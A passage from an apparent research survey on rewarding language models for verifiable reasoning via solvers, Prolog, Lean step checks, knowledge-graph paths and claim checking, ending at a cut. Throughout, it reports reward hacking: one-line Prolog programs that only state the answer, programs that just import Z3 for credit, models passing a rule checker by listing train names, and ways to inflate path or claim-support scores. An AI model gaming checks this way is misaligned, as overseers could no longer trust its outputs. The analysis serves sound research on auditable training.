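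These models were small by 2024 standards, and their outputs were programs, molecules and equations. Jha and colleagues didn't test explanations for human readers, and they don't claim to have improved reasoning in general.

### Rewarding a correct translation

A program can run and give the right answer even though it misrepresents the question. Sun and Meel (2026) tried to prevent this in *SAT-RL* by rewarding the model's translation of the question into a program as well as its answer. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on SAT-Bench, a set of puzzles about whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. A language model had turned a logical formula into a story to make each puzzle, so the correct formalisation was already available.

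The generator reasons in prose, writes a program that calls a solver, receives the output and then answers. Training assigns one of five tools to each question at random: Z3, PySMT, PySAT, OR-Tools or SymPy. Without this step, over 99% of the calls went to Z3. The reward is the sum of four parts:

- 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer
- 1 if the formula in the last program is logically equivalent to the original
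- 0.1 if that program runs and uses the assigned tool
- 0.1 if the answer is in the required format

Because the answers are yes or no, guessing loses a little on average.

The 9-billion-parameter model scored 97.2% on held-out puzzles, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The main baseline, ReTool, let the same model run code but did not reward it for using a solver or getting the formula right. With ReTool, the model scored 83.5%. The smaller model scored 85.4%, compared with 69.1% with ReTool. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 14.1%, but this is a poor measure of its logic because fewer than a fifth of its replies contained an answer in the required format.

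The gap between SAT-RL and ReTool may not be due to the reward alone, because SAT-RL also includes supervised fine-tuning on 1,260 examples of solver use, and its accuracy falls to 54.9% without that stage. Removing only the formula reward is a cleaner test, and it lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 91.2% and the share of programs with an equivalent formula from 94.0% to 80.6%. The formula reward therefore improved the translation, which an auditor would want to inspect, more than it improved the answers. Without it, some programs only imported Z3 and printed a message confirming the import, which was enough to earn the 0.1 reward for running.

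An equivalent formula can still leave out part of the question. In one of Sun and Meel's examples, a puzzle has four conditions about experiments by three scientists, and the generator's program never passes the first condition to the solver. The program still earns full reward because two of the other conditions together force one scientist's experiment to succeed, which makes the missing condition true. The logic is sound, but a reader comparing the program with the puzzle would reasonably think there was a mistake.

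The training also helped with other kinds of puzzle. On 1,901 puzzles from the Enigmata collection, the larger model scored 33.9% before training, 47.9% after ReTool and 59.9% after SAT-RL. In competition mathematics, where formalising the problem is only part of the work, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, or four more correct attempts out of 240.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Z3 programs and repair them over several turns. Across 37 benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. They assessed the quality of the programs separately because a solver's success doesn't guarantee a faithful translation.

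### Programs that only state the answer

Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) report the clearest case of reasoning moving to where the checker cannot assess it, in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 1,750 school maths problems. Each reply contained reasoning in English followed by a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. The program's output counted as the answer.

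They compared three rewards, each building on the one before:

- **The basic reward** gave 2 points if the program produced the right number, 1 for a wrong number and 0.5 for an attempt that ran without producing one. It added smaller amounts for Prolog syntax and for the layout of the reply.
- **The similarity reward** also measured how closely the program resembled a reference program, both in its text overall and in the names it used.
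- **The structure reward** also gave credit for defining intermediate facts or rules and for doing arithmetic inside the program. It cut that credit by 80% if the program simply stated a number as the answer. Early in training, similarity and layout counted most, and correctness and structure counted for more later.

Mellgren and colleagues combined each reward with four prompts. The table gives results on 375 validation problems when the generator could try up to 20 times, stopping at the first program that returned any number. A program counts as structured if it has at least one fact or rule besides the final answer and at least one arithmetic constraint. Each cell lists the results for the basic, similarity and structure rewards, in that order.

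| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Structured programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal template | 85.3 / 84.5 / 82.9 | 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Detailed layout | 89.9 / 84.5 / 83.7 | 1.6 / 3.2 / 89.6 |
| Detailed layout with self-review | 88.5 / 88.3 / 87.7 | 1.3 / 0.3 / 91.5 |
| Every number as a named fact | 66.9 / 73.6 / 62.4 | 94.7 / 92.5 / 90.4 |

The most accurate combination reached 89.9% accuracy but wrote structured programs only 1.6% of the time. In one example, Louise needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them. She bakes half of the rest today and a third of the remainder tomorrow. The generator worked out in English that 10 cakes would be left to bake. Apart from loading a library, its program contained only one rule, which set the answer to *C*, where *C* = 10.

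Running that program confirms only that 10 equals 10. Every step that could have gone wrong is in the English text, which Prolog never processed. If the generator had miscalculated a third of 15, the program would still have run and returned the wrong number. With a full program, an auditor can check each fact against the question, change a number to see how the answer changes, and be certain that the answer came from those facts and rules. An auditor who has only the one-line program must rely on the chain of thought, which may not reflect how the model got its answer.

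Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the basic reward was meant to encourage symbolic reasoning but depended only on the result. The short program was easy to write and probably also more reliable, since a single line that assigns a number can hardly fail to run, whereas a longer program can leave a variable without a value. Once the generator has worked out the answer in English, translating its working into Prolog only adds ways to lose points. The minimal template is a less convincing case of hacking, since it included an explicit instruction to put the final number in the program.

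Supervised fine-tuning on the same data had the opposite effect. The model imitated the reference programs, and about 65% of its programs were structured, but its accuracy was only 21.6% on a single try and 65.1% with repeated tries. Reinforcement learning with the basic reward raised accuracy to 85.3% and 89.9%, but almost all of the structure disappeared.

Mellgren and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and auditability, citing accuracies of 62–74% for the more symbolic programs. Those figures come from the prompt that required a named fact for every number. Under that prompt, even the basic reward produced 94.7% structured programs at 66.9% accuracy, so most of the loss seems to come from the prompt. Comparing rewards under the same prompt gives a better measure of the reward's effect. With the detailed layout, switching from the basic to the structure reward lowered accuracy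 by 21 percentage points on a single try and 6 points with repeated tries. With self-review added, the drop was 2.4 points on a single try and 0.8 points (three problems out of 375) with repeated tries.

Producing auditable programs therefore lowered performance by anywhere from almost nothing to 21 points, depending on the prompt and on how many tries the generator had. These results come from one small model and one set of arithmetic problems. The test for structure is also crude, since a program with one irrelevant fact and one trivial sum would pass it.

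### Lists of examples in place of rules

The Prolog generator at least solved the problem in English. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), which Gupta and Joshi include in their survey, reports that models earned full marks for answers that weren't solutions. The models received facts about trains and their cars, along with a list of which trains were going east. They had to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker ran the proposed rule and compared its predictions with the list.

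A reply that just repeats the list ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east") makes the right predictions and passes. Some replies did this. Others were written as rules, but their conditions named particular cars, so they only restated the list.

To detect such replies, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, kept their colours and other properties, and ran the same reply again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano passed the original check 184 times by listing names. GPT-5 mini did so 59 times at high reasoning effort and never at low effort, and the full GPT-5 did so once.

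None of the models without this kind of reinforcement learning used lists (the closed models' training is inferred). But two Olmo 3 models with such training never used them either. Olmo 3.1, which had more of it, used them 13 times across 1,000 tasks. Training against automatic checkers evidently doesn't always teach this shortcut.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with rewards from the original checker and the other with rewards from the version with new names. For the first copy, the original checker's reward and the reward under new names rose together until about step 250. The original checker's reward then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the second copy, the gap stayed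 close to zero.

The two runs differed only in the checker, so the checker's blind spot very likely produced the lists, although this is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. Changing the names was an easy fix, but it works only because the shortcut depended on names. A long rule that described each eastbound train by its colours and car lengths would still pass, even if it missed the pattern the trains share.

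### Checking every step of an explanation

Another way to keep the reasoning checkable is to have the checker verify each step. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first asked a 7-billion-parameter model to follow its explanation with a complete proof in Lean. Only 13.8% of its outputs on hard problems received full reward, and the proofs that compiled were typically a single automatic command with little connection to the explanation.

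In a later, easier version of the task, the generator writes a short record after each step in English. The record lists the earlier statements the step relies on (at most four), the rule of logic it applies, and the conclusion in formal notation. A prover checks whether the conclusion follows from those statements. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but a step fails, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. Even when all eight replies in a group have the right answer, those whose steps all pass get a higher reward than the others.

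Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 769 synthetic logic problems and compared this reward with one for the answer alone:

| Test set | Reward | Right answer | Right answer with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Hard problems | Answer and steps | 93.0% | 76.1% |
| New, harder problems | Answer only | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| New, harder problems | Answer and steps | 91.9% | 56.1% |

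Before training, the model answered 46.0% of the hard problems correctly and reasoned validly on 9.0%. Training with the answer-only reward roughly doubled its accuracy, but about three-quarters of its correct answers used faulty reasoning. With step checks, that share fell to under a fifth. Results were similar on Knights and Knaves, puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. On puzzles with eight characters, correct answers with valid reasoning rose from 47.9% to 80.9%.

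This is strong evidence that a formal evaluator can make explanations more valid without lowering accuracy, but the size of the effect is less certain. A language model judged whether the reasoning was valid, and itemised steps may have been easier for it to follow than free prose. The problems' premises were also already in formal notation, so the generator didn't have to translate them. And the prover checks the formal conclusion of each step, not the English sentence beside it, so a generator could in principle write a valid formal step next to a misleading sentence.

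A generator could also satisfy a step checker with valid steps that only repeat what it has already established. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards a step only if it is new. A new step must follow from the puzzle's premises without restating one, and must not follow from the earlier steps and the puzzle's general rules alone. Z3 checks these conditions. The reward also includes credit for the right answer, credit for steps consistent with whatever answer the generator gave, and a penalty for contradictions. Credit for the steps counts in full when the answer is right and at half weight when it is wrong.

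The experiments covered four models and three kinds of puzzle, and the method beat the best answer-only training in every case. On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, Qwen3-1.7B reached 54.0%, compared with 38.6% for the best answer-only training, and Qwen3-8B reached 77.9%, compared with 70.9%. Without the reward for new steps, three of the four models did worse on ZebraLogic than with answer-only training, and Qwen3-1.7B fell to 19.3%.

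Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that novelty matters in addition to validity. But a step has to be valid to count as new, and the reward has no other term for valid steps. Removing the novelty term therefore also removed all direct credit for valid steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rewarding novelty from that of rewarding validity.

The novelty reward also made the reasoning shorter and less contradictory. Qwen3-4B averaged 22 steps on the puzzles it solved, compared with 35 without the novelty reward. In failed attempts, it contradicted itself 0.5 times per 100 steps instead of 6.8. Ali and colleagues don't report these figures for answer-only training.

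In this method, the generator translates the clues itself, and Z3 checks its steps against that translation. If the generator mistranslates a clue, its steps could pass every check but solve the wrong puzzle. The method partly guards against this by requiring that the translated clues lead to exactly one answer and by rewarding the correct answer separately.

Related work uses step checks in other ways. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) treats each step as a proof move that must name its rule and the statements it depends on. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026), the model receives the verifier's feedback on each step before writing the next one, so it can correct an explanation as it writes.

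### Questions that resist formal statement

These experiments provide fairly strong evidence about validity in puzzles and short logic problems, but weaker evidence about learning speed, because they mostly compare final scores rather than the number of steps needed to reach a given score. They also depended on material that most questions don't have. SAT-Bench supplied the original formula for each puzzle, the Prolog study had reference programs, and Chen and colleagues had formal premises.

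Of these experiments, the one closest to ordinary prose used reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. Qwen3-8B scored 73.9% on them with Ali and colleagues' method, compared with 67.3% with the best answer-only training. Even these problems state all their rules and have one correct option. For a patient on warfarin, a solver could confirm that the advice follows from HL7's conditions, but not that the benefit of ibuprofen outweighs the risk for this patient. Someone would have to enter that judgement as a premise, even though it is the part of the explanation that most needs checking.

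Mellgren and colleagues tried their Prolog generator on multiple-choice questions in subjects including law, medicine and philosophy, and it answered up to 30.7% correctly. But the prompt asked only for the number of the chosen option, so the program could consist of only that number. Prolog would run such a program without checking any of the law or medicine behind the choice.

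## Training experiments with knowledge graphs and fact collections

A knowledge graph contains the medical or scientific facts that a solver has to take as given, and an evaluator can look for those facts in ordinary prose without translating it first. In training experiments, graph-based rewards usually made generators more accurate, but rewarding the right answer alone produced most of that gain where researchers tested it. Most of the graph checks also only look for words. Checking each claim against a reference text comes closer to judging what a reply asserts. In the main experiment of that kind, the generator learned to decline more questions but didn't answer more correctly.

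### A reward for naming the path

Kansal and Jha's medical questions come from paths through the Unified Medical Language System. Software follows a path of one to three links, or hops, and a language model turns it into a multiple-choice question about a patient. Each question comes with its correct option, its path and a model explanation. Kansal and Jha used supervised fine-tuning on most of the questions, then GRPO on the remaining 5,000. Their largest generator was a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters.

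The reward adds an answer score to a path score. A right answer scores 0.1 and a wrong one −1. The path score depends on coverage, the share of the path's entity words that appear anywhere in the reasoning:

path score = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two path words appear

The maximum is 1.5, and repetitive replies score less. Four extreme cases show how the parts combine:

| Reply | Answer score | Path score | Reward |
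|---|---|---|---|
| Right, names every path entity | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Wrong, names every path entity | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, names no path entity | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, names no path entity | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A wrong answer full of the expected path words therefore scores higher than a right answer with none of them. This should be rare, because the question usually mentions some of the entities and the reasoning tends to repeat them. Once a right answer contains two path words, a wrong answer can't match its score unless the path has more than 24 words.

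The path score matters more when two answers are both right or both wrong. Kansal and Jha sampled only two replies per question, so training depended on which reply scored higher, not by how much. If both answers are right, a single extra path word can decide which explanation training reinforces. If both are wrong, training reinforces the wrong answer that uses more path words. A generator that is right 71% of the time produces two right or two wrong answers in at least 59% of pairs. An answer-only reward provides no training signal for those pairs, so counting words supplies the signal for more than half of the training.

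### How much of the gain comes from the graph

The finished model answered 83.62% of 3,675 test questions correctly. A model trained on all 24,660 examples with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 75.95%. The test paths had two to five hops, while the training paths had at most three. Reinforcement learning added 7.5 percentage points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop questions. On the hardest of five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from 48.93% to 56.75%.

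The model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on this test. However, the same method generated both its training questions and the test questions from the graph, and the two general-purpose models had not trained on such questions.

None of these comparisons separates the path score from the answer score. Kansal and Jha did that only with an 8-billion-parameter model, training it with different rewards for the same number of steps:

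| Reward after supervised fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only (+1 right, 0 wrong) | 79.46% |
| Answer only, with a penalty for wrong answers | 79.54% |
| Path and answer (+1 right, 0 wrong) | 68.03% |
| Path and answer, with the penalty | 82.20% |
| All rewards together | 55.21% |

The best combination gained 11.3 points over fine-tuning alone. Rewarding only the answer gained 8.7 points, so adding the path score accounts for 2.7 points, just under a quarter of the total gain. If the proportion were the same for the larger model, the path score would account for about 1.8 of its 7.7 points. These figures cover only the graph's role as an evaluator, but every question and answer also came from the graph.

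The path score did nearly as well on its own as the answer score. Paths lead towards the right answer, so a reply that names the entities on the path is probably discussing the right option. This overlap would explain why combining the two scores added so little.

Even the 2.7 points are uncertain, because two of the results are hard to reconcile. Adding a constant to every reward in a group has no effect in GRPO. Scores of +1 and 0 differ by 1, and scores of 0.1 and −1 differ by 1.1, so switching between these two schemes hardly changes the balance between the answer and path scores. In groups of two, both schemes would give the same output the higher reward in almost every pair. The answer-only results fit this prediction, with accuracies of 79.46% and 79.54%. But with the path score added, the same switch appears to raise accuracy from 68.03% to 82.20%.

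Kansal and Jha credit the penalty on wrong answers, but with their published constants, the penalty shouldn't have this effect. The runs may have differed in some other way, or training may have been unstable. The 68.03% figure could also be a copying error, since it appears elsewhere in the paper as the result for a different reward. They report only one figure per reward, and if two nearly identical rewards can end up 14 points apart, a gap of 2.7 points should be confirmed with repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

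Adding two more rewards caused the collapse to 55.21%. One measured how many words the reasoning shared with a reference explanation. The other, for "thinking quality", gave credit for exceeding a minimum length, using words such as "first" and "therefore", and including numbered lists.

Without supervised fine-tuning first, the path score did harm. Starting from the untuned 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 64.98%, Kansal and Jha got these results:

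| Training questions | Hours on eight H100 processors | Answer only | Path and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12 | 69.36% | 67.51% |
| 10,000 | 24 | 67.56% | 64.24% |
| 24,660 | 65 | 70.18% | 68.41% |

Kansal and Jha conclude that a model needs to learn the facts before it can learn to combine them. Training took the same time with every reward, so counting path words adds no noticeable time. With the answer-only reward, more than five times as much training added less than one point, so they kept the reinforcement learning stage small. They don't report how accuracy rose during training. After supervised fine-tuning, the best combination of rewards improved the model more in the same number of steps, which is the closest evidence on learning speed.

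### Testing whether the reward verifies reasoning

The published formula for Kansal and Jha's path score only counts entity words, so it scores an assertion and its denial the same. Their pseudo-code, however, describes extracting triples from the reasoning and verifying them, and they argue that the score supervises the reasoning process because it compares a model's assertions with chains of facts.

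One of the paper's examples shows the difference. A 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, is struggling to eat during chemotherapy, and her doctor is considering drugs to preserve her muscle. The trained model correctly chooses the option about anabolic steroids. Some of these drugs can cause birth defects, so she would need contraception. The path printed with the question includes Ewing's sarcoma, brain neoplasms (tumours), hydroxycarbamide (a chemotherapy drug), pregnancy and oxandrolone (an anabolic steroid).

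The explanation mentions Ewing's sarcoma, pregnancy and oxandrolone, but not brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide. Based on those five entities, its coverage is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and its path score would be 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.02 out of 1.5. The model reached the right answer without following the path, yet would have earned about two-thirds of the maximum path score.

Leaving out the other two entities was sensible because the patient has no brain tumour and isn't taking hydroxycarbamide. Both are on the path because the graph links them to neighbouring entities, but neither is a reason for the conclusion. Including them would raise the score but make the explanation worse.

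The explanation also contains a mistake that the path score can't detect. It describes the 17-year-old as "not yet of childbearing age", which is false and undermines the argument for contraception. In the paper's other printed example, the model also answers correctly but calls an infant's tumour a brain tumour, although the question describes a mass in the kidney.

Two examples can't show how common such errors are, but they help explain why the model was most accurate on the longest paths, at 89.33% for five hops. Longer paths should be harder if every hop is a necessary step in the argument. If a reader can answer a five-hop question without the middle of the path, the question doesn't require five steps, so the high score is weaker evidence of multi-step reasoning than it appears.

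### Changing what earns the path score

Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, gave credit for the path only when the answer was right, a form of gating. They extracted a graph of 19,755 triples from a single neuroscience textbook, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one- and two-hop questions, and then trained it with GRPO on 5,000 two-hop questions. A right answer scored 1 plus a path score of up to 0.8, and a wrong answer scored −1. Very long replies lost up to 1 point, but a right answer always scored higher than a wrong one. The path score reached its maximum once a reply named five-eighths of the path, which reduced the incentive to include every entity.

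Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on questions with three to five hops from 87.3% to 89.5%. The gain was larger at five hops (3.2 points) than at three (2.0 points), which Stephen and Jha attribute to the path score. With about 1,000 questions at each length, the difference between those two gains could easily be chance. They also didn't train a version on the answer score alone, so their experiment can't show how much the graph contributed.

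Their printed example, about mice whose movements become clumsy when researchers silence certain neurons, has the same weakness as the medical one. Stephen and Jha say the model's explanation identifies these neurons as local interneurons and links them to the cerebellum, but neither "interneurons" nor "cerebellum" appears in the explanation. It mostly reuses phrases from the question and its four options, including "motor commands" and "sensory consequences" from the correct option. An evaluator that counts words can't distinguish a model that works out the relevant concepts from one that copies them from the option it has chosen.

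*Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check, which counted a triple only if its subject, relation and object all appeared in the model's reasoning. It trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer general-knowledge questions with part of a graph in the prompt. To find a reference path, software searched for connections between the question's entities and the answer, and a language model discarded those that didn't fit the question. The reward combined the share of the path's triples found in the reasoning with a score for the answer.

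Requiring the relation partly fixes the weakness in the path-coverage reward, but the three pieces of text can appear anywhere in the reasoning. A reply could mention Carol, London and "lives in" in three unrelated sentences, or deny that Carol lives in London, and still get credit. The match is also literal, so a paraphrase of the graph's label for a relation could earn no credit. And because the triples are in the prompt, the generator can earn the reward by copying them.

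In the ablation, removing the path reward reduced the share of questions with a correct answer among the predictions from 82.6% to 81.5% on one question set and from 92.8% to 90.2% on the other. A stricter measure, which also penalises missing and extra answers, fell by 3.1 and 4.0 points. These effects are modest, similar in size to the path score's contribution in the medical ablation. The path reward is added in a second stage of reinforcement learning, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training if the comparison run skipped that stage.

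The path reward also shortened the output, by 26% on one set and 8% on the other. GPT-4o-mini rated the shorter output slightly more comprehensive and relevant. Yan and colleagues measured the share of the reference path that the model found. It rose from 61.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 68.9% with answer rewards alone and 72.3% with the path reward added, so answer rewards again accounted for most of the gain.

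### Using the graph as a source or a map

A developer can also let the generator search the graph while it reasons. Wang and Yu (2026), in *KG-Hopper*, trained a model to write the name of an entity between search markers. A tool then looked up that entity and inserted the relevant triples into the text, and the model continued from there. The reward had four parts:

- 0.5 for the first search and 0.3 for the second, with nothing for any more
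- 0.5 for using the required markers for reasoning, searching and answering
- up to 1 for the reasoning, as judged by a 70-billion-parameter language model
- 1 for a right answer, as judged by a smaller language model

The generator earns the search reward for looking something up, whether or not it uses what it finds. A response with two searches, the right markers and a wrong answer earns 1.3 plus its reasoning score. A response that answers correctly from memory, without searching, earns 1 plus its reasoning score, because it gets neither the search reward nor the format reward. The rewards for searching and format could therefore outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

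Wang and Yu removed each of the four parts of the reward in turn and tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on eight sets of questions. On average, accuracy fell by 0.4 points without the search reward, 0.5 without the format reward, 2.0 without the reasoning reward and 7.9 without the answer reward. The answer reward therefore had by far the largest effect, although Wang and Yu describe the reasoning reward as the most important part. Reinforcement learning with all four parts beat supervised fine-tuning by an average of 6.9 points. The method doesn't need much data, since the initial fine-tuning used only 500 examples and reinforcement learning used 2,000.

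These results are better evidence about the effect of access to a graph than about using one as an evaluator, because the graph supplied facts while a language model judged the reasoning. Wang and Yu also had GPT-4o judge answers without a reference answer. Accuracy fell by 5.0 points on average but was still higher than with no answer reward.

Most questions in the real world come without a reference path. *RLKGF* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for one by building a small graph of facts relevant to the conversation. It simulates how information would flow through the graph from the entities in the question to those in the reply, and uses the result as the reward. On four sets of medical conversations, this improved diagnostic accuracy significantly more than feedback from another AI model. The method suits medical conversations, where nobody has labelled the best reply.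 But a strong connection in a graph shows only that two things are related. Warfarin and ibuprofen are closely connected because combining them is dangerous, so a reward based on connection alone could favour a reply that recommends the combination.

### When judging paths doesn't improve diagnosis

In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to recognise valid knowledge-graph paths also becomes better at diagnosis. For each clinical note on an intensive-care patient, they searched the Unified Medical Language System for paths of up to two hops from the findings in the note. A path counted as valid if it ended at one of the patient's recorded diagnoses. In the main task, the model read the note and picked the one valid path out of ten. The training data contained 27,535 paths from 326 notes.

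Supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO raised the path-picking score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 19.34 to 85.03. The scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100. Khatwani and colleagues then asked the same model to write diagnoses for new patients, the task the paths were meant to help with. It scored 12.98, down from 21.10 before any training.

Other training methods did less damage, but few of them helped. Averaging the weights of two path-picking versions of the model gave a diagnosis score of 21.70, compared with 22.71 for fine-tuning directly on diagnoses. Gemma-7B scored 22.50 before training and 22.17 at best after it. Qwen3-8B improved from 5.73 to 19.47, though direct fine-tuning raised it to 22.19. Results were better on multiple-choice medical questions, where the best version of Qwen3-8B scored 56.97%, compared with 44.22% before training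 and 50.59% after fine-tuning on such questions.

The scoring is part of the problem. In one example, a model completed a path with "Hyperkalemia" and was marked wrong because the reference answer was "K excess", another name for the same condition. A reward based on exact labels would train the model to reproduce the graph's wording as well as its medical knowledge, and a doctor writing notes might use neither label. The definition of a valid path is also loose, since a path can end at the right diagnosis without being the reason for it.

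Kansal and Jha attribute the poor transfer in Khatwani and colleagues' experiment to the lack of a curriculum that builds from simple facts to longer chains. They may be right, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Khatwani and colleagues rewarded the choice of a path and then tested free-text diagnosis from hospital notes. Kansal and Jha rewarded answers to multiple-choice questions and tested the same kind of question, written from the same graph. Neither result therefore shows whether a path reward would transfer to hospital notes. Khatwani and colleagues' result does show that a higher score on graph reasoning is poor evidence of better diagnosis.

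### Checking one claim at a time

An evaluator can check more than an explanation's wording by extracting each claim and checking whether a source supports it. In *Lung-R1* (2026), a model for diagnosing lung disease, the evaluator labels each medical claim as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported by a knowledge graph. Half of the reward depends on the diagnosis, a quarter on this support, and a quarter on whether the relations in the explanation are consistent with the graph, including their direction. Checking direction would catch a reply that reversed cause and effect, which counting entities would miss. But if each part runs from 0 to 1, a wrong diagnosis with fully supported reasoning earns 0.5, the same as a correct diagnosis with unsupported reasoning.

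*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applied claim checks to "slow-thinking" models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into single facts and checks each one against passages from a knowledge base. The factuality reward is the share of facts that the passages support, from 0 to 1. A right answer adds 2 points, a refusal adds 1 and a wrong answer subtracts 1. Following the required format adds 1, and failing to follow it subtracts 1.

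Each answer score is one point higher than in the earlier example, where a cautious reply sends the patient to a pharmacist. Taken alone, these scores therefore make guessing the better choice only above the same two-thirds threshold.

The headline result is that wrong answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 78.00% to 57.67% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Refusals rose from 20.33% to 40.67%. Converting the percentages into counts out of the 300 test questions, and adding the other versions that Ren and colleagues trained, shows where the improvement came from:

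| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23 | 250 | 27 |
| Format reward only | 6 | 222 | 72 |
| Format and claim checks | 6 | 242 | 52 |
| Format and answer scores | 6 | 182 | 112 |
| All three rewards | 5 | 173 | 122 |
| All three, but −1 for declining | 3 | 236 | 61 |

The full method produced 61 fewer wrong answers and 61 more refusals, and the number of right answers stayed at five. This improves the model's reliability but not its knowledge. A patient asking about warfarin is much better off with a refusal than a confident mistake. Supervised fine-tuning raised the number of right answers to 23, but it also made the model answer more often and get more questions wrong.

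The claim checks contributed little to the drop in errors. Training on them alone, without the answer scores, led to slightly more wrong answers than the untrained model gave. Adding them to the answer scores removed nine more wrong answers, too few to mean much in a sample of 300. Giving the model credit for declining to answer mattered far more. When declining was penalized instead, the model still declined more often at first, but later went back to guessing.

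The claim checks had a different effect on a Chinese version of the test. When trained with only the format reward and answer scores, the model gave 12 right and 123 wrong answers and declined the other 165 questions. When trained with claim checks as well, it gave 20 right and 175 wrong answers. Rewarding supported claims apparently made the model more willing to answer, but most of the additional answers were wrong.

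Claim checks may help reasoning more than recall. With only the format reward and claim checks, the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 40.91% to 47.47%, and it solved three more of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition. With all three rewards, its GPQA score fell to 36.87%. In a second evaluation with five answers per question, the model trained with the full method scored 46.97%, up from 45.45% before training. The results vary too much to show a clear benefit, but they don't suggest that claim checks seriously damage reasoning.

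Ren and colleagues also report that the share of supported facts in the reasoning rose steadily during training. The method aims for this increase, but the reward also measures it directly. A generator can raise the share by learning to reason from better facts, or by leaving out anything the evaluator might not find. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims and the source supports eight, for a score of 0.8. Deleting the two unsupported claims raises the score to 1, and so does deleting everything except one supported claim.

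The path-coverage reward has the opposite bias, because adding another entity never lowers coverage and may raise it. But the formulas alone don't determine how long explanations become. The path reward in *Explore-on-Graph* made the output shorter, apparently by reducing fruitless searching. Replies in the KnowRL experiment also became much shorter. Ren and colleagues argue that the model stopped inventing long chains of reasoning for questions it couldn't answer, while still reasoning at length about hard problems. That fits the rise in refusals. But their evaluation only counts right, wrong and declined answers, and doesn't test whether the shorter explanations omit something a reader needs, such as the dose limit for paracetamol.

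## Training experiments with written rubrics and principles

A fact checker can flag a false claim about warfarin but not a missing dose limit, which a written rubric can require. In training experiments, written standards moved models towards the behaviour that the text described. It is less clear how much a rubric adds, because in one of the main experiments, a judge that compared replies with a reference answer produced nearly the same gain without a rubric.

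### From principles to particular criteria

The evaluator in these experiments is a language model that reads the question, the standard and one or two replies in a single prompt. It then picks the better of two replies, answers yes or no to a criterion, or grades a reply. When the standard is a general principle, the evaluator has to work out what it means for the question, most of which is already spelled out in a criterion written for that question.

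Developers can also use examples to limit the judge's discretion. The grading prompt in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes what each level of a scale means and includes worked examples with their correct grades. The judge must give a reason that quotes or paraphrases its evidence before grading.

When people write the criteria, they may add requirements that nobody stated. *RubricBench* (2026) has annotators write two to ten yes/no criteria from the request alone, before they see any replies, so that they can't tailor the criteria to a reply they prefer. Its guidelines give the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which implicitly requires rest breaks and accessible routes. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns criteria from comments that experts leave on drafts. Its rubric for research proposals grew from five criteria to nine during this process.

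Training needs rubrics for thousands of questions, so language models write most of them, often from a reference answer. The template in *MetaRubric* (2026) requires the model to name the facts that support each criterion and label that criterion's severity, from "nice to have" to "contraindication". *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics, which another model grades from 0 to 4. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, the judge reads source material that the generator never sees.

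The point of view a rubric is written from affects its criteria, even when a model writes it. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) asks a model to write one rubric as a linguist and another as an AI researcher, then merges them. The linguist's instructions stress ambiguity and whether the wording suits the audience, while the AI researcher's rubric emphasizes technical correctness and citations. A pharmacist's rubric for warfarin would probably also differ from a patient's.

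### Early experiments on harmful requests

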